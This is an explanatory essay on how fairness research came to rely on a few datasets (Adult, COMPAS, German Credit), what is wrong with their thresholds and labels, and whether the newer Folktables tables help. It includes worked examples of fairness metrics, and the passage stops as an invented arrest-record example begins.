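# Overused datasets in fairness research, and whether AI safety testbeds repeat the pattern

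## Why a research field settles on a few datasets

Algorithmic fairness is a field of computer science that studies whether software treats different groups of people comparably. The software it studies makes or informs decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or who waits for trial in jail. Researchers measure differences between groups and devise methods to reduce them. To test a method, they need a table with one row per person that lists the person's circumstances, an outcome to predict, and a protected attribute, which is a characteristic such as sex or race that defines the groups being compared. The field's experiments use three such tables most often. UCI Adult holds answers to a 1994 US census survey, and the task is to predict who earned more than $50,000. COMPAS holds the records of defendants in one Florida county, and the task is to predict who would be arrested again.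 German Credit describes 1,000 borrowers of a German bank in the 1970s, and the task is to predict who repaid on time.

When most papers in a field test their methods on the same few datasets, the field has a dataset monoculture. Methods may then improve only on those datasets, even as researchers publish more papers. Research on AI safety, which tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, raises the same concern because it relies on testbeds. These are artificial settings such as small simulated worlds, lists of harmful requests, or models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. Fairness research is a useful precedent because critics have had years to assess the value of its datasets.

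In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) reviewed 558 fairness articles from seven major conferences and several specialist workshops between 2014 and mid-2021, and found 226 datasets in them. Adult appeared in 118 articles, COMPAS in 81 and German Credit in 35. Only nine datasets appeared in ten or more articles, and more than 100 appeared just once, partly because some were not public.

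Those figures put Adult in about a fifth of the articles, but the sample includes work on images, language and search rankings, where a census table is no use. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) looked only at papers on fairness interventions for tabular data. These interventions change a model's data, training or final predictions to reduce a measured disparity. Of the 324 papers that ran experiments, 249 used Adult (77%), 166 used COMPAS (51%) and 97 used German Credit (30%). The average paper tested on 2.7 datasets. Heavy reliance on a few datasets is therefore found mainly in the part of the field that proposes remedies.

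Researchers have also kept using the same few datasets despite the criticism. Nepomuceno and Petrillo (2025), in *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness*, examined 95 software engineering studies, using a search updated in September 2025, and found Adult in 48, German Credit in 37 and COMPAS in 30. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, checked a set of papers from 2023 and found practices largely unchanged, apart from a quick uptake of Folktables, a newer family of US census tables. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still presented Adult and COMPAS as "two canonical fairness benchmarks", and *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) drew all six of its test tasks from Adult, COMPAS and a credit-scoring table.

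### How the habit formed

Adult and German Credit had been available since the mid-1990s in the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a free archive at the University of California, Irvine, and both had columns that looked usable as protected attributes. Fabris and colleagues think the datasets probably owe their status to a few influential works, including early papers on discrimination in data mining by Pedreschi and colleagues (2008) and Calders and colleagues (2009), and the news organisation ProPublica's 2016 investigation of COMPAS, a risk score that US courts consult. ProPublica published its data with the story. Barenstein's *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) points out that researchers used the data as published and seldom examined how ProPublica had assembled it.

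Software made the popular datasets even easier to use. AI Fairness 360, an open-source toolkit from IBM, supplies cleaned versions of them along with code for fairness interventions. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) took its versions of COMPAS, Adult, German Credit and Bank Marketing (a table of sales calls by a Portuguese bank) from the toolkit for reproducibility, which is a good reason. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) asserts that its five datasets, including Adult and COMPAS, need no additional cleaning for fairness research, although Fabris and colleagues had concluded three years earlier that COMPAS needs more cleaning than ProPublica's standard procedure provides.

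Researchers also reuse datasets because a new method has to beat an old one, and the old one has published results on Adult or COMPAS. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) lists the serious objections that other researchers had raised against COMPAS, accepts them, and reports results on COMPAS anyway, because the earlier method it improves on had used that dataset. Hort and colleagues likewise advise anyone who wants a simple comparison with existing work to use at least Adult and COMPAS, then describe the criticism of both. Few researchers seem to feel the lack of other data. In the survey by Hort and colleagues, 40 papers named further fairness measures as useful future work, and eight named further datasets.

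A dataset's popularity eventually becomes a reason in itself to use it. *FairRF* (2026) introduces its five datasets as widely adopted in the literature. Elstner and Potthast (2026), in *Representation Fidelity*, chose German Credit because it ranked third in the popularity ranking by Fabris and colleagues, a survey that questions whether the dataset suits general use. They also had reasons specific to their study, which examined how well a form describes a loan applicant. They wanted a single real task with few columns, and they argue that old data and skewed sampling matter less for that purpose than for credit scoring.

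This history explains why the field settled on these tables, but not why it uses so few. Other areas of machine learning also concentrate on a few datasets. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) studied 133 kinds of machine-learning task in Papers With Code, an online catalogue of papers and the datasets they use. For each task they computed a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is half the average difference in use between pairs of datasets, divided by the average use, and it ranges from 0 when papers use all datasets equally to 1 when they all use the same one. The median across tasks was 0.60 in 2020. (For income, the coefficient is about 0.41 in the United States and 0.63 in South Africa, the most unequal country in the World Bank's figures.) Controlling for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated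 that the coefficient rose by 0.11 between 2015 and 2020. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all use.

Other counts also show research concentrating on a few datasets. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) found that the top 10% of language datasets drew as many papers as all the other language datasets combined. In computer vision, the top 5% drew as many as the rest. In every field that *DataFinder* (2023) examined, more than half of the papers with public data used at least one of the field's five most-used datasets. A single dataset appearing in 77% of papers is still extreme by comparison, though the comparison is loose because papers on fairness interventions for tabular data are a much narrower group than a whole field.

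A shortage of data cannot be the whole cause. Koch and colleagues found that in most tasks researchers had created more datasets than they had borrowed from elsewhere, but papers used the borrowed ones more. They argue that a good score on an established benchmark (a fixed dataset or set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare methods or models) brings recognition, whereas researchers first have to explain a good score on an unfamiliar one to reviewers. If they are right, publishing more datasets will not by itself end a monoculture.

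### What a shared test is good for

Shared tests are still useful. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024), written from the perspective of repository curators, lists among their uses direct comparison between techniques, a sanity check during development, teaching material, and a cheap first step before trials in domains where errors hurt people. Sharing also matters because data on people are expensive to collect, and European data-protection law restricts the most sensitive kinds, such as religion and health. A free dataset lets a student with a laptop take part in the research.

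Shared data also guard against a researcher picking or building test data that favor the method, which can happen without any dishonesty. In the synthetic dataset that fairness papers most often imitate, Zafar and colleagues generated 4,000 labels, drew two features for each from bell curves, and assigned the protected attribute by a weighted coin toss. The designer decides every property of such data. Fabris and colleagues value the three popular tables partly because they come from real human processes, and partly because readers know the author did not make up the data to fit the algorithm.

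Comparability, the benefit that defenders cite most, is weaker than it seems. Simson and colleagues looked at nine papers that used Bank Marketing and found seven different combinations of file version, protected attribute and coding of that attribute. They trained 13 models under each combination and ranked them by predictive performance and by the gap in error rates between groups. The performance rankings agreed fairly well across combinations, with an average rank correlation of 0.75 (1 means identical order, 0 means no relation), but the average for the fairness rankings was 0.04. Fairness results from papers that name the same dataset may therefore not be usefully comparable. This favors the toolkits, which at least standardize the coding, although they also entrench the use of the same datasets.

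### The quantities that fairness papers measure

In an invented example that illustrates the standard measures, a bank uses a model to approve or reject 100 loan applicants from each of two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay (base rate) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| Approved, among those who would repay (true positive rate) | 48 of 60 (80%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Approved, among those who would default (false positive rate) | 8 of 40 (20%) | 14 of 70 (20%) |
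| Approved overall | 56 of 100 (56%) | 38 of 100 (38%) |

The base rate is the share of a group for which the outcome being predicted is true. Write S for the group, Y for the actual outcome (1 for repayment) and Ŷ for the model's prediction (1 for approval). The three most common fairness criteria are then:

- Demographic parity: each group receives approvals at the same rate, Pr(Ŷ=1 | S=A) = Pr(Ŷ=1 | S=B).
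- Equal opportunity: true positive rates match, Pr(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, S=A) = Pr(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, S=B).
- Equalized odds: true positive rates match and so do false positive rates, which adds Pr(Ŷ=1 | Y=0, S=A) = Pr(Ŷ=1 | Y=0, S=B).

The bank's model satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds but misses demographic parity by 18 percentage points. A group's approval rate is TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p), where p is its base rate and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. If both groups have the same TPR and FPR, their approval rates differ by (TPR − FPR) × (p_A − p_B), which here is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. The gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or if TPR equals FPR, which would mean the model's approvals carry no information about who repays.

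Part of the disparity that a paper reports comes from the dataset it uses. If the same model, with the same error rates, were used in a town where the base rates are 50% and 45%, the gap in approvals would fall to 3 points.

Hort and colleagues counted 109 different fairness measures in the literature, but the average paper reported two, and 45% of papers reported only one. The most common was demographic parity, expressed as a difference between groups, which 136 papers used. About 90 used equal opportunity and about 50 used equalized odds. The scoring can also hide violations. The survey's formula for equalized odds adds the signed gaps in true positive and false positive rates, so gaps of +10 and −10 points produce a perfect score of zero even though the model violates both parts of the criterion.

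Fairness interventions can act before, during or after training. Pre-processing changes the training data, for instance by relabelling some borderline cases. In-processing changes the training, typically by adding a penalty for disparity to the quantity that the model minimises, or by adding a constraint that caps disparity. Post-processing adjusts the trained model's output without changing the model, for example by setting a different approval threshold for each group. Of the 341 publications in the survey, 212 used in-processing, 123 used pre-processing and 56 used post-processing, with some combining approaches. Pre-processing and most post-processing methods can in principle work with any type of model, yet 70% of publications tried their method on only one type.

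### Three ways a narrow set of tests can mislead

When many research groups try many methods on the same records and publish the ones that score well, some of those methods will have scored well by chance. The field can collectively tune its methods to one sample this way even if no single author does anything wrong. The effect is larger on small datasets. If a researcher holds back 300 of the 1,000 rows of German Credit for testing, a model that is right 75% of the time has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. Among 100 methods of identical merit with independent errors, the best would look about six points better than the average by chance alone. On Adult, with some 45,000 usable rows, the same calculation gives less than one point. Real methods tend to fail on the same people, which makes the gap smaller, but fairness scores make it larger because they rest on the smaller number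 of people within each group.

Even a method whose results don't depend on such luck can fail elsewhere, because the dataset describes an unusual population. American workers in 1994, defendants in one county and people to whom a German bank had already granted loans in the 1970s may not represent the people assessed with a model today. This is a concern about external validity, which is whether a result found on one dataset or in one setting holds in others. Tuning to one sample also threatens external validity, but a larger sample of the same population would fix that problem without making the population more representative.

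The most awkward possibility is that a score measures the wrong thing. A score has construct validity if it measures what its users say it measures. Longjohn and colleagues describe a benchmark as, ideally, a proxy for a real task, but a proxy can fail to reflect the task. In fairness data the usual cause is label bias, error in the recorded outcome that differs between groups, as when arrests are used to measure crime. In the bank example, suppose the files wrongly list as defaulters the six people in group B who would repay but whom the model rejects. Group B now has 24 recorded good borrowers, and the model approves all of them. The recorded true positive rate is 100%, against 80% in group A, so an intervention that enforces equal opportunity on these files could equalize the recorded rates by rejecting creditworthy people in group B. Fabris and colleagues describe the problem using two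 spaces, the construct space of what researchers want to know and the observed space of what someone recorded; a model can be fair in the observed space but unfair in the construct space.

New data can partly distinguish these failures. A drop in scores on a new sample from the same source indicates tuning to the original sample. A drop that appears only with data from another place or decade indicates that the original population was unrepresentative. A faulty label can survive both checks, because new records from the same kind of police force or bank may contain the same error. To catch it, researchers have to find out how the labels were recorded.

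## UCI Adult: predicting who earned over $50,000 in 1994

Adult has 48,842 rows, one per person, and 14 features, including age, education, occupation, marital status, race, sex and weekly working hours. Its label records only whether the person's income exceeded $50,000. Barry Becker of Silicon Graphics extracted the rows from US census data, and he and his colleague Ronny Kohavi donated them to the UCI Machine Learning Repository. According to the repository's *Adult* page, Becker kept only people older than 16 who had an income above $100, worked at least some hours a week and had a survey weight above one. The weight, an estimate of how many Americans a row represents, is one of the 14 features. Kohavi used the dataset in 1996 to test a general-purpose classifier.

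The UCI page gives the source only as the 1994 Census database, which could mean any of several surveys. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) traced the rows to the Annual Social and Economic Supplement of the 1994 Current Population Survey, a household survey that the US government uses to estimate employment and income. They rebuilt the table from the survey's records, producing 49,531 rows, slightly more than the original, and found exact matches for 13 of Adult's 15 variables (the 14 features plus the label). The rebuilt table also restores each person's income in dollars, so anyone can now test thresholds other than $50,000.

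### Where the $50,000 line falls

The $50,000 threshold was high at a time when the median income was $26,000. Ding and colleagues put $50,000 at the 76th percentile of US income overall, the 88th among Black people, and the 89th among women.

Those percentiles are also the accuracy of a classifier that ignores every feature and always answers "no". It is right about everyone who earned $50,000 or less, which is about 76% of people overall, 88% of Black people and 89% of women. The table compares these figures with the accuracy Ding and colleagues reported for a logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted features to estimate a probability.

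| | Always "no" | Logistic regression | Gain | Share of the rule's errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 76% | 85% | 9 points | about 38% |
| Black people | 88% | 91.4% | 3.4 points | about 28% |
| Women | 89% | 92.7% | 3.7 points | about 34% |

The model is more accurate for Black people and for women than for the population as a whole. This is unusual, since models often do worse on historically disadvantaged groups. The accuracy is higher because few people in either group earned over $50,000, so guessing "no" is usually right. Compared with always guessing "no", the model removes a smaller share of the errors for Black people and for women than it does overall. A researcher who measured fairness by gaps in accuracy could conclude from Adult that the model works well for these groups.

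The true positive rates, which equal opportunity compares, also can't be calculated from the accuracy figures. Of 1,000 women, about 110 earned more than $50,000, and a model with 92.7% accuracy misclassifies about 73. If all 73 were high earners, the model correctly classified only 37 of the 110, a true positive rate of 34%. If all 73 were low earners, the true positive rate is 100%.

The rule that always answers "no" also satisfies demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds perfectly, because its positive prediction, true positive and false positive rates are zero in every group. On Adult, replacing an ordinary logistic regression with this rule gives a perfect fairness score and lowers accuracy by nine points, but the resulting model is useless. An intervention that merely makes a model answer "yes" less often moves it in the same direction, and the reported loss of accuracy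 will look modest.

### What happened when the line moved

With dollar incomes restored, Ding and colleagues tested how far results on Adult depend on the $50,000 threshold. They made a series of datasets from the same people, with thresholds from $6,000 to about $70,000. At each threshold they trained gradient-boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. The models' accuracy and the size of their violations of demographic parity and equal opportunity all changed substantially with the threshold.

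They then applied one well-known intervention of each type. The pre-processing method re-encodes each person's features to hide their group while keeping information that helps prediction. The in-processing method trains a series of models on reweighted data and combines them to satisfy a fairness constraint. The post-processing method adjusts the model's decisions separately for each group.

Achieving demographic parity or equal opportunity reduced accuracy much more when the income threshold was near $25,000 than when it was near $50,000. When the in-processing method enforced demographic parity, the violation of equal opportunity grew steadily as the threshold rose. At high thresholds, so few people earned above the threshold that estimates of true positive rates became very uncertain, and Ding and colleagues could no longer meaningfully compare the methods on equal opportunity.

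Enforcing parity reduces accuracy more near $25,000 than at $50,000, partly because of the "no" rule. The $25,000 threshold is close to the median, so always answering "no" is right for only about half of the people. A trained model does far better than that and has more accuracy to lose, whereas at $50,000 always answering "no" limits the loss to nine points.

The gap in base rates also determines how much accuracy a flawless predictor must lose to reach demographic parity. Its rates of positive predictions for men and women differ by exactly that gap, so it has to misclassify some people to make them equal. It loses the least accuracy by changing decisions only in the smaller group, and the loss is then the gap multiplied by that group's share of the table. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), which studies how much disparity remains after a model meets several fairness criteria, gives the gap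 between men and women in Adult as 19.9 percentage points. Women make up about a third of the rows, so even a flawless predictor would lose about 6.6 points of accuracy. If a lower income threshold widened the gap to 30 points, the loss would be 10. The gap has to shrink toward zero at very high and very low thresholds, where nearly everyone is on the same side, so it is widest somewhere in between.

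The experiment shows that the accuracy lost by making predictions fairer, which hundreds of papers have estimated on Adult, depends heavily on the arbitrary $50,000 threshold. If the dataset's donors had set the threshold at $25,000, the same interventions would have appeared to reduce accuracy considerably more. The experiment covers three interventions and one survey, and it does not show that the methods that performed best on Adult are bad.

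### The replacement

Ding and colleagues released new data along with the criticism. Their software package, Folktables, downloads records from the American Community Survey, a much larger annual survey by the US Census Bureau, and turns them into five prediction tasks:

- ACSIncome: whether a person earned more than $50,000.
- ACSEmployment: whether a person has a job.
- ACSPublicCoverage: whether a person has public health insurance.
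- ACSMobility: whether a person lived at the same address a year earlier.
- ACSTravelTime: whether a worker's commute takes more than 20 minutes.

Each task covers the 50 states and Puerto Rico in each of five years, which makes 255 datasets per task. The national ACSIncome table for 2018 has 1,664,500 rows, about 34 times as many as Adult.

Ding and colleagues considered base rates when designing some of the tasks. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the 20-minute threshold for commutes is roughly the median, and that ACSMobility includes only people aged 18 to 35 because most older people don't move, which would make "same address" too safe a guess. For income, however, Ding and colleagues kept the $50,000 threshold so that the task could substitute for Adult.

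What $50,000 bought in 1994 cost about $85,000 in 2018, so by then far more people earned above the threshold. Predicting "no" for everyone is right for 63.1% of people in the national ACSIncome table, compared with 76% in Adult. The change is greater in California, where *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) reports that 41.1% of people in its 2018 data earned more than $50,000. Predicting "no" is therefore right for 58.9% of them, while a logistic regression reaches 81.8%. That gap of 23 points, against nine on Adult, leaves much more room to measure how far an intervention lowers accuracy. However, the improvement is partly an accident of inflation, and it differs between states. Both the software and the rebuilt Adult let users choose another threshold.

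The differences between states are the strongest argument for the new data. When Ding and colleagues enforced fairness constraints state by state, accuracy fell by anywhere from less than one percentage point to about five. A paper that used one state could therefore conclude that fairness constraints barely reduce accuracy, or that they reduce it considerably, and either conclusion could be correct for its data. When they trained models in one state and tested them in another, accuracy and fairness violations rose or fell unpredictably. Across years, accuracy drifted but fairness violations stayed fairly stable. The disparities between groups persisted in the larger and more recent data.

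If a fairness result from one US state does not hold in another, even with the same survey and the same label, there is little reason to expect a result from the 1994 data to hold for loan applicants or job seekers today.

### How much of the problem Folktables solves

The new tables nearly remove the risk that a method wins by luck on one small sample, but only if researchers use the rows, and many don't. *Privacy Cost as Equity Input* (2026) pooled about 843,000 people from California, Texas and New York, then drew 50,000 of them, about the size of Adult. One experiment in *The Pokémon Theorem* uses at most 20,000 rows at a time. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026), which is about advice for people a model has rejected, tested on 36 datasets but used smaller versions of the Folktables tables because of the size of the full ones.

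Folktables is also better documented. Papers that use Adult report different numbers of people in it. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) gives 47,621, *Privacy Cost as Equity Input* gives 46,033 after cleaning, and *Bias Begins with Data* (2025), which presents a collection of 44 fairness datasets named FairGround, lists 32,560, one fewer than Adult's official training file contains. Folktables puts the filters into shared code, which should prevent such discrepancies, but some remain. FairGround's ACSEmployment has 3.2 million rows, while *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) lists 2.3 million for the same task.

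Folktables improves representativeness only within the United States. *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) acknowledges that the data are US-centric and adds other datasets for that reason. Folktables also lets researchers choose which state and year to report. The same paper chose Alabama because fairness violations there are large. This is a sensible way to find a disparity worth reducing, but a method may help less on average across states than it does in Alabama.

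Other papers use the same familiar subset. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, *The Pokémon Theorem* and *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) all use the 2018 data for California. California is large and diverse, and using the same data makes papers easier to compare. But if this becomes the habit, the field will have replaced one overused dataset with another and left most of the 255 versions unused.

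Using a different survey does not fix the problem with what the income task measures. Lenders and employers make decisions that can be unfair to people, but predicting that someone earns more than $50,000 is not that kind of decision, and it is hard to say what the person gains from it. Fairness papers still treat the positive prediction as the favorable outcome because the criteria require one. A method that equalizes these predictions may be good, but its score on ACSIncome measures fair lending no better than its score on Adult did. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* at least drops the arbitrary threshold and predicts income itself, on a logarithmic scale.

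### Whether researchers have switched

So far, researchers have more often used Folktables alongside Adult than in place of it. *Privacy Cost as Equity Input* and *The Pokémon Theorem* both use Adult, COMPAS and ACSIncome. So does *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?* (Arcolezi, Alishahi and colleagues, 2025), which studies how anonymizing data affects fairness. Adding a dataset helps readers see whether a result on Adult holds on newer data with a different base rate.

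Some of these papers also respond to the criticism of the threshold. Arcolezi and colleagues use the rebuilt Adult, set the threshold at the median income by default, and then vary it to see whether their conclusions change. *Where to Intervene?* sets the ACSIncome threshold at the median, which is $38,000 in its Utah data, but leaves Adult at $50,000. *Privacy Cost as Equity Input* keeps $50,000 for both datasets so that the tasks match.

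Folktables looks like the default in research on tabular foundation models, which learn from many tables and can then make predictions on a new one without further training. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* builds its main evaluation from 120 Folktables tasks and puts Adult, COMPAS and German Credit in a supplementary set of 12. *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models* also uses Folktables for its main experiments. Large comparisons of fairness methods had switched to Folktables earlier. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023), for example, used all five tasks.

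There is little sign that software engineering researchers are switching to Folktables. *FairRF* and *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* use no Folktables task. Folktables is also absent from Nepomuceno and Petrillo's list of the nine most-used datasets, even though the ninth appeared in only five studies. Use is similarly low in federated learning, in which several organizations train a shared model without pooling their data. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* calls Adult overused and finds it in 33 of 48 works. Five of the 48 used any Folktables task, and one used the rebuilt Adult with a $25,000 income threshold. Some of those works are older than Folktables, so the survey understates how willing researchers are to use it now.

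Software explains some of the delay. *Where to Intervene?* frames every task as a yes/no question about two groups, partly because all of AI Fairness 360's interventions support that form. A researcher who wants to use dollar incomes or five racial groups cannot use some of the toolkit. By contrast, the user guide for the open-source toolkit Fairlearn states in its *Adult Census Dataset* section that the new data are meant to replace Adult.

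Adult's reputation also keeps it in use. In November 2026, Grazioso et al. called it arguably the most studied benchmark dataset in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* and cited the "well-established consensus" around it, though they also ran their own data-quality check. They needed a task with more than two possible outcomes and said the literature offers few real datasets of that kind for fairness research. *FedCF* (2025) had already made one from ACSIncome by dividing incomes into four brackets.

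## COMPAS: arrest records treated as the truth about crime

Unlike Adult, the COMPAS data concern a real decision about whether a defendant goes home or stays in jail before trial. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial questionnaire and scoring system from Northpointe, now called Equivant. In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answer the questionnaire on arriving in jail. The software turns the answers into scores from 1 to 10, including one for the risk of recidivism (committing another crime). Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

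In *Machine Bias*, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) told the public that the software was biased against Black people. A companion article, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, explains how the journalists built their data. They obtained the scores of 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014 through a public records request to the sheriff's office, and kept the 11,757 whom the county had assessed before trial. To find out what these people did next, the journalists downloaded about 80,000 criminal records through April 1, 2016, from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. Typing errors in the records caused false matches in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases.

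The journalists counted people as recidivists if they were arrested again within two years of being scored. They excluded traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing. They compared error rates using a table of 7,214 people, which is the file most fairness researchers have used.

### Two measures of bias

ProPublica treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would have a new arrest. Its counts for the two largest racial groups were:

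| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Had a new arrest (base rate) | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Scored medium or high, among those with no new arrest (false positive rate) | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Scored low, among those with a new arrest (false negative rate) | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Had a new arrest, among those scored medium or high (positive predictive value) | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

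ProPublica based its accusation on the error rates. Among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Among those who were rearrested, white defendants were more likely to have a low score.

Northpointe replied that ProPublica had chosen the wrong measure. It pointed to the last row, which shows that a medium or high score meant about the same chance of a new arrest for people of either race. This property is called predictive parity. Other critics of ProPublica tested calibration, which requires the chance of a new arrest to match between groups at every score from 1 to 10, and found that COMPAS passed.

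Both sides calculated correctly but answered different questions. A judge reading a score wants to know how often such scores prove correct, while a defendant who would not reoffend wants to know the chance of being wrongly scored as high risk.

### Why both could be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that one equation ties the disputed numbers together:

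FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

Here p is the group's base rate, PPV is the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. The equation follows from counting people in a group of N. Of the pN people who have a new arrest, the tool flags (1−FNR)pN. For every correct flag there are (1−PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1−p)N people who have no new arrest gives the false positive rate.

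Suppose a tool is used on two groups of 1,000 people. In each group, 60% of the people it flags are arrested again (its PPV), and it misses 40% of those who are arrested again (its FNR). In a group with a base rate of 50%, 500 people are arrested again and the tool flags 300 of them. It also flags 200 of the 500 people with no new arrest, a false positive rate of 40%. In a group with a base rate of 40%, the tool correctly flags 240 people and wrongly flags 160 of the other 600, a false positive rate of 27%. The tool is equally reliable in both groups by Northpointe's measure, but people with no new arrest are more likely to be flagged in the first group.

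So unless its predictions are perfect, a tool with equal PPVs and unequal base rates must have unequal false positive rates, unequal false negative rates or both. In ProPublica's data, if Black defendants had the white base rate of 39% but kept their own PPV and FNR, their false positive rate would fall from 45% to 27%. Most of the gap that ProPublica reported is therefore what the equation predicts for a score that satisfies Northpointe's criterion.

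The gap can still cause harm. Chouldechova considered a simple sentencing rule that gives people with high scores the longest permitted sentence and everyone else the shortest. Among people who do not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between the groups equals the difference in their false positive rates multiplied by the range of permitted sentences. With ProPublica's rates and a range of 12 months, among defendants who would not reoffend, Black defendants would serve about two and a half months more on average than white defendants.

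Giving Black defendants the same false positive rate as white defendants while keeping PPVs equal would raise the false negative rate for Black defendants to around 70%, a large loss of accuracy. Chouldechova thought it might be better, at least in some cases, to let the PPVs differ instead, for instance by using a different cutoff for each group.

### The people who should not have been in the file

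The base rates in this argument were wrong. ProPublica had meant to exclude anyone with less than two years of follow-up, and its *Technical Response to Northpointe* defended one analysis on the ground that it included only people with two years of data. Barenstein, an economist, checked this in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* by plotting defendants by COMPAS screening date. The criminal records ended on April 1, 2016, so the two-year file should have included nobody screened after April 1, 2014. It included 998 such people, all of whom had a new arrest.

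ProPublica's code kept people in the file if they had two years of follow-up data or a new arrest within two years. A defendant screened in October 2014 was therefore kept if they were arrested again that December, but dropped if they had no new arrest.

ProPublica's file has 3,251 recidivists among 7,214 people, a base rate of 45.1%. Removing the 998 recidivists that ProPublica should not have kept leaves 2,253 among 6,216, or 36.2%. The file has 44% more recidivists than it should.

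Removing the 998 recidivists changes every statistic that depends on the proportion of recidivists. The base rate falls from 51% to 43% for Black defendants and from 39% to 30% for white defendants. The positive predictive value falls from 63% to 55% for Black defendants and from 59% to 49% for white defendants. The false positive rates stay the same, because they are calculated only from people with no new arrest, and Barenstein removed none of those. The overall false negative rate barely changes, from 37.4% to 37.3%, because 62% of the removed recidivists scored medium or high, compared with 63% of those who remained.

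ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds after its mistake is corrected. The correction slightly weakens Northpointe's defence, since the gap in PPV grows from about four points to about six. Northpointe had used the same file for its reply without noticing the error.

Barenstein thinks the practical importance may be limited, because Northpointe is unlikely to have made the same mistake when it developed the score. The mistake matters more for a benchmark. On ProPublica's file, COMPAS classifies 65% of people correctly, while predicting that nobody will have a new arrest is correct for 55%. On the corrected file the figures are 66% and 64%, so the advantage over a rule that ignores every feature shrinks from ten points to two. As with the income threshold in Adult, this changes how much accuracy a fairness intervention can appear to lose. Researchers had been measuring that loss on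 the uncorrected file for three years before anyone published a report of the error.

### What an arrest record leaves out

Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) argue in *It's COMPASlicated* that the COMPAS data would be unsuitable as a general benchmark even without processing errors, chiefly because a new arrest is not the same as a new crime. Police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, according to FBI figures cited by Chouldechova. Some of the people recorded in the data as not reoffending must therefore have reoffended without getting caught.

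Arrest records distort comparisons between groups more when police catch a larger share of offenders in some groups than in others, as they clearly do for drug crimes. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites surveys suggesting that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it.

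Many researchers have hoped to avoid the problem by counting only violent crimes, where police have less discretion. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, tested this on about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. Within a state, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates for murder and rape. For robbery and assault, arrest rates were generally higher for white offenders, largely because police forces that dealt with a larger share of Black offenders made fewer arrests. The data include only crimes that police knew about, and Florida is not among the 16 states. Still, the results show that label bias can go in either direction depending on the crime and the place. The main COMPAS label combines all kinds of crime, so a researcher cannot correct it by assuming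 that arrests always overstate offending by Black defendants.

The label also does not match the legal purpose of the decision. US courts accept few reasons for jailing someone before trial, mainly preventing flight and violent crime, but the label counts a new arrest for almost any offense. It covers two years, although many cases close sooner and arrests after that have no bearing on pretrial release.

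The outcomes in the data also depend on whom judges released, because only people who are free can commit a crime that leads to a new arrest. If judges released Black defendants only when they looked especially safe, but released white defendants more freely, the two groups in the dataset would differ in ways it may not record. A model that is fair to the people in the dataset could then be unfair when used on everyone who comes before the court.

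The other columns have problems too. ProPublica used the sheriff's racial categories, which treat Hispanic as a race, so nobody could be recorded as both Hispanic and Black. Bao and colleagues cite research on other criminal justice data in which officers recorded race inconsistently for everyone except people they had listed as Black. The count of prior arrests, one of the most useful columns for prediction, reflects past policing. Bao and colleagues quote a former public defender in New Orleans, who recalled that three past arrests suggested only that a Black man had been living in the city, while a white man with three was really bad news.

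Finally, even with perfect labels, a researcher could not learn from a table of scores whether a court treats people fairly, because judges decide how to use the scores and in most places can ignore them. Across risk tools, "high risk" has meant anything from a 10% to a 42% chance of a new arrest. Cook County, Illinois, adopted a tool whose guidelines rule out using it to recommend detention, but then recommended detention for people with the highest score.

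### Equal opportunity on the wrong label

A method can satisfy equal opportunity on arrest records and still treat offenders unequally. In the invented example below, 500 people reoffend in each of two groups, but police watch one group more closely. The tool relies heavily on past arrests, so it tends to give low scores to people who avoid arrest.

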